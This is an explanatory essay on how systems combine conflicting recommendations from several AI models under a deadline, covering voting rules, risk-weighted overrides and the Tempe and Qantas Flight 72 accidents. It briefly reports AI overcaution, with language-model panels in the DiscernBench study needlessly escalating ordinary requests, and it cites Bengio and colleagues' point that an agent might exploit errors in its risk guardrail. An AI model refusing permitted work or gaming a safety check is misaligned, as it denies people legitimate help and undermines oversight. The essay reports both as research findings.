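# How to decide when AI models disagree and there is no time to reach agreement

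## Why a system must act before its models agree

An ensemble is a set of models that each judge the same situation and recommend an action. A driverless car may run several object detectors on the same stretch of road. A hospital may give one patient's record to several language models, each acting as a different specialist. The car can only brake or not brake, so the ensemble needs a resolution rule, which is a procedure for turning the models' recommendations into one action. The rule matters when the models disagree and the system must act before anyone can find out which of them is right.

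Designers build ensembles because single models make mistakes. An object detector can report objects that are not there, mislabel objects, or miss them, according to Nagao and Machida's *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026). A second detector with different weaknesses can catch some of these errors, but a copy of the first is much less useful because it may fail in the same way. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) therefore recommends models with different designs or training data. The members of an ensemble also do not have to be equals. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, for example, describes a system that pairs an AI driving model with independent safety checks.

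The same reasoning applies to language models. The simplest methods in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) are to average the models' predictions of the next word or to take a majority vote on the answer, and the gains are larger when the models make different errors. The book also notes that running several models adds delay, which matters a good deal when time is short. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) separates systems that choose one model before it answers, systems that merge the models' output while they are still writing, and systems that combine finished answers. Only the last kind produces several complete recommendations that may conflict.

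Disagreement is not a defect in such a system. Combining classifiers (models that assign labels) is useful only if they sometimes disagree, as *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) puts it. What the designer does about the disagreement then determines how much of the benefit survives. Nagao and Machida illustrate this with an image that contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors examine it. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. No resolution rule can recover the dog, and no reasonable rule throws away the person. At least one detector is right about two objects in three, a share they call coverage, and both are right about one in three, which they call certainty. For any voting rule,

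certainty ≤ reliability of the whole system ≤ coverage,

and here the bicycle decides where between one third and two thirds the system lands. A rule that accepts whatever any detector reports will keep the bicycle, along with every phantom that either detector produces. A rule that demands unanimity will drop both.

### How models come to disagree

The simplest disagreements are about facts. For example, one detector labels a shape on the road a person and another labels it a plastic bag. They may use different cameras, or they may use the same image but have been trained differently. There is a right answer, and a closer look would usually reveal it, but that takes time.

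Models can also agree on the facts but differ about how bad each outcome would be, and more sensor readings will not settle that difference. Suppose two models both estimate a 10 percent chance that a person is ahead of the car. One rates a collision as 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and the other rates it as 5 times as bad. If each recommends the action with the lower expected harm, the first recommends braking and the second recommends driving on.

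Language models offer the best evidence that such differences are real. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. One asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve leading models, scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models diverged. The models often split by company. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found systematic differences between providers, though from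 a small sample.

By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten leading models made almost identical value-based choices across 3,000 real-world dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to provoke conflict, and often worded them to favour one side, so their figures do not predict how often models will disagree in ordinary use. A near-perfect correlation shows that models share broad priorities, but they can still disagree on the particular case that a system must decide in seconds.

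The remaining source of disagreement is a situation that the designers did not prepare one or more of the models for. A detector trained on few night scenes will still return a label at night, in the same format and perhaps with the same confidence as at noon. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) treats high disagreement among the models as a sign that the input lies where the training data were thin.

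Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can be a poor guide to whether they are wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that disagreement involves no comparison with the training data. Members that have learned much the same thing will agree closely even when they are wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement tracked error in a family of five models that predict the results of actions. The rank correlation was 0.678 under the familiar conditions of the task but only 0.027 under random conditions, where the system most needed a warning. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. When training fixes the answer completely, every member converges on it and the disagreement vanishes, however much remains unknown. When training leaves the answer open, the disagreement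 mostly reflects the random numbers from which each member started. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two extremes.

A more direct method is to let a model decline to judge. In the clinical system of *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), each specialist model votes to keep a diagnosis, refuse it, or stay neutral. If all the non-neutral votes agree but do not outnumber the neutral ones, the system treats the panel as lacking the expertise to settle that diagnosis. This depends on the models recognising the limits of their own competence, which is a demanding requirement.

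### Doing nothing is also a choice

Whatever the cause, the system receives one recommendation to act and another not to. If its designers wrote no rule for this case, the car keeps moving, because that is what it does without an instruction. Continuing therefore becomes the system's rule for resolving the disagreement, even though its designers didn't choose it.

Such gaps are common in published designs. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 designs in which several language models argue over a question for a number of rounds. Only 97 had a formalised and implemented way of settling the debate. Some of the other 54 may leave the answer to a user, but readers would often have to guess what happens when the models fail to agree.

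A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the effect an accidental rule can have on the road. One night in March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the car labeled the object a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object 0.4 seconds later. Over the next four seconds, the lidar label switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle.

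Uber's software chose among conflicting labels by favouring certain sensors and more recent readings. But each change of label discarded the object's tracking history, and without a history the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, outside the car's path. The conflict over labels therefore kept the car going, even if nobody intended this, and the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

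### The running example

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, puts the general problem simply. A car is following another, and some of its sensors indicate that it should brake hard while others do not. What should it do? The example below is an invented version of this question, and its numbers stay the same throughout.

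A driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) is 60 metres from a stationary object. The object is either a person or something harmless, such as an empty bag. If the car doesn't slow down, it will reach the object in 3 seconds.

The car has about 1.6 seconds to decide, not 3. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is 20² / (2 × 7), or about 28.6 metres. The car must therefore start braking within the first 31.4 metres, which it covers in about 1.6 seconds. This is the deadline, the last moment at which a choice can still change the outcome.

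Engineers have separate names for the two moments. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, defines time to collision as the time until two road users collide on their predicted paths, and time to brake as the latest moment at which braking can still prevent a collision. Other manoeuvres have their own deadlines, so a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to swerve. The example allows only braking, and it leaves out the delay between a command and the brakes' response, as well as the benefit of slowing down before a collision.

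In Tempe, the deadline for stopping had already passed when the software recognised the emergency. The car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second, and Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. Even if the brakes had acted instantly, the car would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop, and the pedestrian was roughly 23 metres away. The NTSB found that the car could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate, again assuming no brake delay, it could just have stopped in time. A deadline therefore depends partly on physics and partly on the limits the system's designers set.

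Three models assess the object in the example:

| Model | Probability that the object is a person | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Brake |
| B | 0.04 | Continue |
| C | 0.02 | Continue |

The models disagree about a fact, and the car cannot determine in 1.6 seconds whether one of them is also in a situation it can't handle reliably.

The system can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is taking protective action when there is no hazard, such as when a car brakes hard for an empty bag. A missed hazard is failing to take protective action when there is one, such as when the car drives on into a person. In the example, each mistake has a penalty in arbitrary units.

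| | The object is a person | The object is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Car brakes in time** | 0 | 10 (false alarm) |
| **Car continues** | 100 (missed hazard) | 0 |

Braking hard for a false alarm can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Uber therefore had its software delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In the Tempe crash, that delay used up nearly all the time left before impact.

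Ordinary accuracy scores don't show how a false alarm differs from a missed hazard. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, observe that standard scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose measuring each error by the braking it would demand. In one recording, a detector reported a phantom object ahead for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required severe braking, but the required braking added up to 7.2 metres per second of lost speed over the whole episode. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle for about 16 seconds, and the relevant measure was the peak required deceleration, 2.4 metres per second squared. The harm from a false alarm of this kind builds up over time, whereas the harm from a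 missed hazard depends on the worst moment. The ratio of 100 to 10 in the example represents that difference only crudely, and a different ratio could change which action is best.

The car can spend part of its 1.6 seconds collecting another reading, if the reading is worth the delay. If the models still disagree afterward, a rule has to determine the action, and there are four main candidates. Majority voting takes the action that more than half of the models recommend. A risk-weighted override lets a minority warning prevail when the harm it warns of is serious enough, given its probability. Human arbitration passes the disagreement to a person, whose decision is final. A default policy applies an action, or a ranking of the models, that the designers chose in advance.

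## Majority voting

Majority voting is the easiest of the four rules to run. A computer can count three votes almost instantly, and the time doesn't depend on what the votes are. Designers don't have to estimate how bad a collision or a needless stop would be, so they can use the rule even if they disagree about those figures. The rule also masks a fault in one of the three detectors. If one reports phantom objects all day, the car still behaves correctly whenever the other two are right.

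Procedures more elaborate than a vote often add little. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared a simple vote among five language-model agents with debates in which the agents read one another's answers and revised their own over two, three or five rounds. Across seven benchmarks, debate consistently beat a single agent but did not reliably beat the vote. Most of the gain came from having several answers rather than from discussing them. But the advantage can depend on the task. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), voting improved results by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, while procedures that seek consensus improved them by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks. Neither experiment imposed a deadline of seconds, which would favour the vote further because every round of discussion adds delay.

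### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. The voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

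Suppose three models are each right 90 percent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right with probability

0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972,

or 97.2 percent of the time. Adding two models cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, and with five such models it would be below 1 percent.

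Real models seldom meet these assumptions. Shared influences, such as the same misleading evidence, tend to make them right or wrong together. Models that are accurate on average can also be wrong more often than right in some situations, and the theorem implies that adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. If three independent models are each right only 40 percent of the time on dark, wet roads, their majority is right about 35 percent of the time, so the car would make better decisions there with a single model.

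### What a split vote is worth

The 97.2 percent figure is an average over all votes, most of which are unanimous. To judge majority voting as a way to resolve disagreements, a designer needs to know how often the majority is right when the vote is split.

Condorcet had a formula for this too. If h voters are on one side and k on the other, and each voter is right with probability p, the probability that the larger side is right is

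pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), where m = h − k.

Only the margin m counts. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) points out that a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 rather than 12. In a 2–1 vote, two opposing votes cancel and leave a margin of 1, so the formula reduces to p and the result is worth the same as one model's opinion.

| Vote of three models, each right 90% of the time | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
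|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 2–1 | 27% | 90% |
| All votes | 100% | 97.2% |

When the models disagree, the majority is no more reliable than a single model is across all cases, but it is still the better side to follow. Always following the same model instead would give the right answer in only about 63 percent of split cases, because a split means that at least one model is wrong, and it may well be that one.

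Condorcet's formula also assumes that the two answers were equally likely before anyone voted. List replaces this with a prior probability r, which is how likely the first answer was beforehand. The probability that a majority for that answer is right becomes

r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ).

This makes a large difference when hazards are rare. Suppose only one in 100 of the objects that a car meets on a certain road is a person. With the same three models, a 2–1 vote for "person" raises the probability of a person to only about 8 percent, while a 3–0 vote raises it to about 88 percent. Most 2–1 votes to brake on that road would be false alarms. If the models recognise harmless objects more reliably than they recognise people, or the reverse, the total number of votes matters as well as the margin.

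### Weighted votes

So far every model has been equally accurate. If one is much better than the others, giving each an equal vote can waste its advantage. Nitzan and Paroush studied the best way to combine people of unequal ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the result: each vote should have a weight proportional to

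log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the voter's probability of being right. The group then takes the side with the greater total weight.

The formula follows from how each vote changes the odds. A vote for "person" from a model of accuracy p multiplies the odds of a person by p / (1 − p), and a vote against divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)) and the rule adds up the weights on each side. This is the most accurate rule possible if the models' errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

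If three models have accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, their weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85. The best model outweighs the other two combined (1.70), so it wins even when both oppose it. It should win, because it is right about 78 percent of the time in such conflicts. An equal vote among the three would be right only 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the best model alone.

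In that example the weaker models never change the result, but weaker voters can make a weighted vote more accurate. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90 percent of the time, an equal vote of all five is right 87.7 percent of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time. In the weighted vote, the best two decide the result when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

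*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for ensembles of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that an equal vote is optimal when all members are equally accurate, as when a system samples several answers from one model.

A weighted vote is as quick to count as an equal one, but the designers must know how accurate each model is. They usually learn this from past cases, which may differ from the present one. In the example with accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, suppose the first model's accuracy drops at night while the others' stays the same. If it falls below about 0.845, the other two models should outvote the first when they agree with each other, but a system that keeps the daytime weights will still follow the first model.

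### The vote in the braking example

In the running example, only model A recommends braking, so the vote is 2–1 and the car continues.

Majority voting uses each model's recommendation and discards its probability estimate. Model A puts the probability of a person at 0.60, but the result would be the same if it were 0.99. If B and C recommend braking only when a person is more likely than not, they could both have estimated 0.45 instead of 0.04 and 0.02, and the car would still have continued. Weighting the votes by past accuracy would not restore this information, because the weights measure a model's usual accuracy, not the strength of its current warning. They would change the result only if A's weight exceeded the weights of B and C combined.

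The result of the vote doesn't depend on the penalties either. In the example, the penalty is 100 for a missed hazard and 10 for a false alarm, but the vote would come out the same if these were swapped. This means the designer doesn't have to estimate the penalties. The designer could require only one vote to brake, or all three, but would then have to decide which mistake is worse. An equal vote suits cases where both mistakes are about equally bad, which isn't true of emergency braking.

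### Late votes, ties and flicker

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that everyone votes on the same question and that the court waits for all the votes. It therefore doesn't cover the problems that arise when a car's models run at different speeds on a changing scene.

A late vote does no harm if the other two agree, because two out of three is already a majority. If the other two disagree, the system has to wait for the third, so the disputed cases are also the slowest. If the third vote misses the deadline, the system can treat that model as absent, which leaves a 1–1 tie, or reuse the model's previous vote. But at 20 metres per second, a vote that is half a second old describes the road as it looked from 10 metres back, and the car in the example has only 31.4 metres in which to start braking.

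Ties can occur even when every vote arrives on time. An ensemble with an even number of members may divide equally, and three models that choose whether a car brakes, swerves or continues may each pick a different action. Some systems respond by abstaining, or returning no answer. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (Matsuda, Machida and Lo, 2026) tests this approach with models that suggest sequences of library functions to programmers. The system filters out requests that probably involve rarely used functions, then combines the models' suggestions. With five models and a simple majority vote, 83.1 percent of the suggestions it accepted were correct, while the best single model was right 46.3 percent of the time on the same task. But the system rejected 69 percent of requests. A programmer who gets no suggestion can look the function up, but if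 the car's models abstain, the car continues as if they had voted to do so.

The majority can also change from one count to the next. A system that recounts 25 times a second produces 40 results in 1.6 seconds. If B's estimate hovers around the level at which it recommends braking, the majority can switch repeatedly between braking and continuing, and each time the car releases its brakes, it uses up road that it needs for stopping. Designers can prevent this by acting on a majority only after it has lasted for a set time, but in the example, waiting half a second would leave only 1.1 seconds before the deadline. The alternative is to keep using the last trusted result while the inputs are unstable, but this can also fail, as an airliner accident in 2008 showed.

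### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew when its nose suddenly dropped at 37,000 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, though less severely. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop.

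The aircraft had three sensor units that each measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers lower the nose. A false high reading could therefore make the aircraft dive needlessly.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values. This is the numerical equivalent of a majority vote, because one wildly wrong value cannot be the middle one if the other two are close together. Angle of attack was an exception. According to the ATSB, sensor 1 was on the left of the aircraft, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. Airbus had seen a failure of this kind on a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when sensors 2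 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the unit that was right. It then redesigned the procedure, which in its final form had four parts:

1. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how quickly that average could change.
2. They compared all three sensors with the median 25 times a second. If one of them differed from it by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
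3. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they stopped using new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, with no limit on how far it could jump and no new comparison with the median.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new one at that point. The procedure handled a sensor that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, a sensor that drifted, and a single brief spike.

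On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending repeated spikes. Airbus later reconstructed the first pitch-down in simulations. A spike from sensor 1 made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds. The spike lasted less than a second, too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the hold ended, another spike gave a reading of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged this with the 2.3 degrees from sensor 2 and obtained about 26 degrees, a value at which the aircraft would be close to stalling or already stalled. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not have countered this with their controls.

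The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so the median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees. The comparison among the sensors had also correctly identified sensor 1 as the outlier, but the computers used its reading anyway because a timer had run out. The fault was in the procedure built around the vote, and a plain median would have prevented the failure. However, the 1991 test flight had given Airbus a good reason not to rely on sensors 2 and 3 to outvote sensor 1. Its procedure protected the aircraft when two sensors were wrong together, but left it vulnerable to a single sensor that gave wrong readings twice.

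Timing caused a further problem inside the flight computers. Each computer calculated on two separate channels and compared the results to detect its own faults. The channels were designed to read the sensors at slightly different moments, which normally made the checks more robust. But during the spikes, the time difference gave them different values for the angle of attack, and the first computer registered a fault. Control passed to other computers that used the same procedure, and one of them commanded the second pitch-down.

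Airbus had analysed the danger of two units failing together and estimated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour, but it had not identified the danger of repeated spikes from one unit. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so the procedure was reliable by most standards. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory, added further checks that the three sensors agree, and had the computers reject a unit whose angle-of-attack readings are inconsistent or oscillate.

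### Replacing a language model with a vote

Many systems built from language models use another language model, an aggregator, instead of a vote. The aggregator reads the recommendations and makes the final decision. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) compares the two methods.

The researchers took 600 situations from sources such as accident investigations and emergency-management records. In each, someone makes a request, and the system must cooperate, refuse, or escalate to a higher authority. They worded every request in four ways, giving 2,400 cases: neutrally, urgently, with an appeal to authority, and with an appeal to what others are doing. In the main design, three specialists examined each case, one for policy breaches, one for hidden harm and one for the need for oversight, and an aggregator then decided. The same language model played all four parts. The researchers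 repeated the test with eight models. They also tried replacing the aggregator with a strict majority vote on the specialists' initial recommendations.

The averages across the eight models were as follows. The figures for the vote leave out the roughly 6 percent of cases it could not settle.

| | One model alone | Specialists and aggregator | Specialists and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.1% | 55.5% | 59.7% |
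| Needless escalation, when the right answer was to cooperate or refuse | 3.8% | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Same decision for all four wordings | 83.9% | 72.6% | 84.0% |

The vote reduced needless escalation for seven of the eight models, and the eighth never escalated needlessly under either method. It also made decisions steadier for all eight. For example, a security analyst asked a librarian for published government reports, the kind of request the librarian's service exists to answer. Two specialists recommended cooperating. The oversight specialist recommended escalating because the subject was security, and the aggregator followed that recommendation. A vote would have correctly favored cooperating.

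The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The vote was right more often than the aggregator for six of the eight models, but if its unsettled cases count as errors, its average accuracy falls to about 56 percent, hardly better than the aggregator's. When the specialists disagreed, the aggregator was right more often than their majority for every model, though by less than 5 percentage points for half of them. A single model did about as well as the specialists with a vote, using a fraction of the computation. The panel was unusual because each specialist had to look for a particular reason not to comply, so a more balanced group might vote better.

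The number of unsettled cases also varied by model, from 2 of the 2,400 to 491. In most of these cases, the three specialists had each recommended a different action. Sheshanarayana and Magar could leave unsettled cases out of their scores, but a system with a deadline would need a second rule to decide them.

A majority vote also discards every lone warning, including the correct ones. With Mistral-Small-24B, the model whose aggregator was most responsive to such warnings, exactly one specialist recommended escalation in 818 cases. The aggregator escalated in 69.8 percent of them. Escalating was a mistake in 50.6 percent of the 818 cases, but it was right in 19.2 percent, and a majority vote would not have escalated in any of those.

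## Letting a serious warning override the vote

A warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong, because a missed hazard can be far worse than a false alarm. The risk-weighted override calculates how probable a hazard has to be before the system should act. It uses the models' probabilities and how bad a missed hazard or a false alarm would be, which a majority vote does not include. A computer can do the arithmetic about as fast as it can count votes.

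### The expected-cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the object in the road is a person. If the car continues, it incurs a cost of 100 whenever there is a person, so its expected cost is 100p. If it brakes, it incurs a cost of 10 whenever the object is harmless, so its expected cost is 10(1 − p). Braking is better when

100p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.091.

In general, the system should take protective action when the probability of the hazard exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed hazard. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.001.

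Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form in which correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* applies the same reasoning to medicine. It describes the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected value. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

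The formula takes one probability, and averaging the three models' estimates in the example gives (0.60 + 0.04 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.22. Braking then has an expected loss of 0.78 × 10 = 7.8, and continuing has an expected loss of 0.22 × 100 = 22, so the car brakes. With these probabilities, it would brake as long as a missed hazard is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so designers could put that ratio at 5 or 500 and still agree about this case.

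### Averaging the estimates or taking the worst

A more cautious system could use the highest estimate, 0.60, instead of the average. A less cautious one could use the geometric mean of the odds (the probability of a person divided by the probability of a harmless object). Multiplying the three models' odds and taking the cube root gives about 0.108, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.098. All three methods lead to braking here, though the geometric mean does so only narrowly.

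The methods differ more when the warning is weaker. The table shows how high A's estimate must be to make the car brake if B's and C's estimates stay the same.

| Method | Combined probability in the example | Estimate from A needed for braking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.60 | above 0.09 |
| Average | 0.22 | above 0.21 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.098 | above 0.54 |
| Majority vote | none | no estimate is high enough |

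*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to prefer the ordinary average and the geometric mean. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and proves that these two averages and everything between them always score at least as well as the members do on average. It also constructs cases outside that range in which the combination does worse. However, a single member that reports a probability of zero forces the geometric mean to zero, which cancels every warning from the others.

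The threshold already includes the costs that this score leaves out. It is as low as 0.091 only because a missed hazard is so much worse than a false alarm, so a system that also puts the highest estimate into the expected-cost formula is cautious twice.

Extra caution can still be worthwhile when a failure is final and the models are unreliable. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) tested this in Ant-v4, a simulated task in which certain failures end the run. A planner that combined its ensemble's predictions pessimistically did much better than one that combined them optimistically. The optimistic planner favoured plans that at least one member rated highly, and these failed when the model was slightly wrong. Because the comparison was with optimism, it doesn't show that using the worst estimate beats using a plain average.

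An average can also understate the models' combined evidence. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) discusses forecasters who share some evidence and each have some of their own. In the version with the strongest worst-case guarantee, each of n forecasts has a weight of 2/(n + 1) instead of 1/n. With three forecasters, this puts the combined forecast 1.5 times as far from the starting point as the average.

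The effect can be much larger. Suppose one in 100 objects on the road is a person, and each model's estimate already accounts for this. B's 4 percent and C's 2 percent are weak evidence *for* a person, because both are above 1 percent. If the three models used entirely separate evidence, their estimates would combine to about 93 percent. If half of all objects were people, the same estimates would combine to about 0.1 percent. Designers seldom know how much their models' evidence overlaps, and a plain average is a reasonable compromise when they don't.

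### A bound on the probability of harm

An average still gives every model an equal say. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the danger by imagining a committee of wise members whose theories about the world all fit the evidence equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the member who holds it is in a minority, the committee's average can greatly underestimate the harm an action would cause. The only way to be certain of avoiding this is to use the committee's highest estimate.

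Theories are rarely equally credible in practice, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability. This is its initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. For each proposed action, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts. It then takes the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as an upper bound. If the bound is above a set limit, the system rejects the action.

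Given enough data, the true theory has the greatest weight. Another theory can then have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does. The theory the system selects therefore never predicts less harm than the true one.

If models A, B and C were theories in this sense, A's estimate of 0.60 would usually set the bound. B would have to be more than 15 times as plausible as A, or C more than 30 times, to displace it. The method therefore gives weight to a lone warning without letting a very implausible theory block every action.

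This first bound assumes independent observations from a source that does not change. A second bound drops that assumption. To compute it, the system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories kept. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

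Suppose A, B and C started with equal weights and now have weights of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, so α must be less than 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. A's weight is above that threshold, so its 0.60 becomes the bound. If the designers chose an α of 0.1 instead, A would be excluded and the bound would fall to B's 0.04. The car would then continue, but the designers would no longer have their 95 percent guarantee.

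Both bounds require the true theory to be among those the system considers, which is a demanding condition for a system with only three object detectors. The system must also calculate the weights correctly, and someone must define harm. The first bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much. Bengio and colleagues add that searching for the cautious theory at the moment of decision may be slow, and that an AI agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. They also give no limit on how far the bounds may overestimate harm.

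Their experiment shows why that last problem matters. An agent repeatedly chose among 10 arms, like the levers of slot machines, for up to 25 steps. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features earned rewards. The agent learned about the list from its rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails, which blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. One guardrail used the weighted average of the theories' estimates, two used the bounds, and one used the true risk, which the others had to estimate.

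With α close to 0, the second bound blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the weighted average. The first bound was about as restrictive as the second with a low α. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer a bound to an average, except that designers can make the bound stricter when they need to.

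Even the cheating guardrail often let the agent die when the limit was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each would kill the agent in about 93 percent of episodes. A risk that looks acceptable for one decision may be far too high for a system that makes thousands.

### When one alarm is enough

Many models raise an alarm or don't, and report no probability. The simplest override for such models is to act if any one of them raises an alarm. To see how well this works, take three models with independent errors. Each raises a false alarm in 2 percent of harmless cases and misses 5 percent of hazards, and one case in 1,000 is a hazard. In a million cases, the results are:

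| Alarms required | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58,749 | 0.1 |
| Two | 1,183 | 7 |
| Three | 8 | 143 |

Requiring one alarm instead of two prevents about seven missed hazards and causes about 57,600 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is at least 8,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two alarms instead of three is worthwhile once a missed hazard is about 8.7 times as bad. In the running example it is 10 times as bad, so the best rule is majority voting, which requires two alarms out of three.

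This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the car should brake although only one model recommends it. The same expected-cost rule applies in both cases, but the probability of a hazard differs. In the table, hazards are so rare that a single model's alarm, considered by itself, means only a 4.5 percent chance of a hazard. If the other two models raise no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, which is lower than it was before any of the models ran and far below the threshold of 0.091. In the braking example, A reports a probability of 0.60, and the average of the three models' estimates is 0.22, which is above the threshold.

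Tests with language models also show that a lone dissenter is usually wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models debate 1,754 questions. The final vote was 2–1 on 686 of them, and the minority was right on 175 (25.5 percent). Siding with the minority every time would have cut overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. But accuracy treats overruling a correct minority and following a wrong one as equally bad. If the first were more than about 2.9 times as bad as the second, always siding with the minority would be better on these figures.

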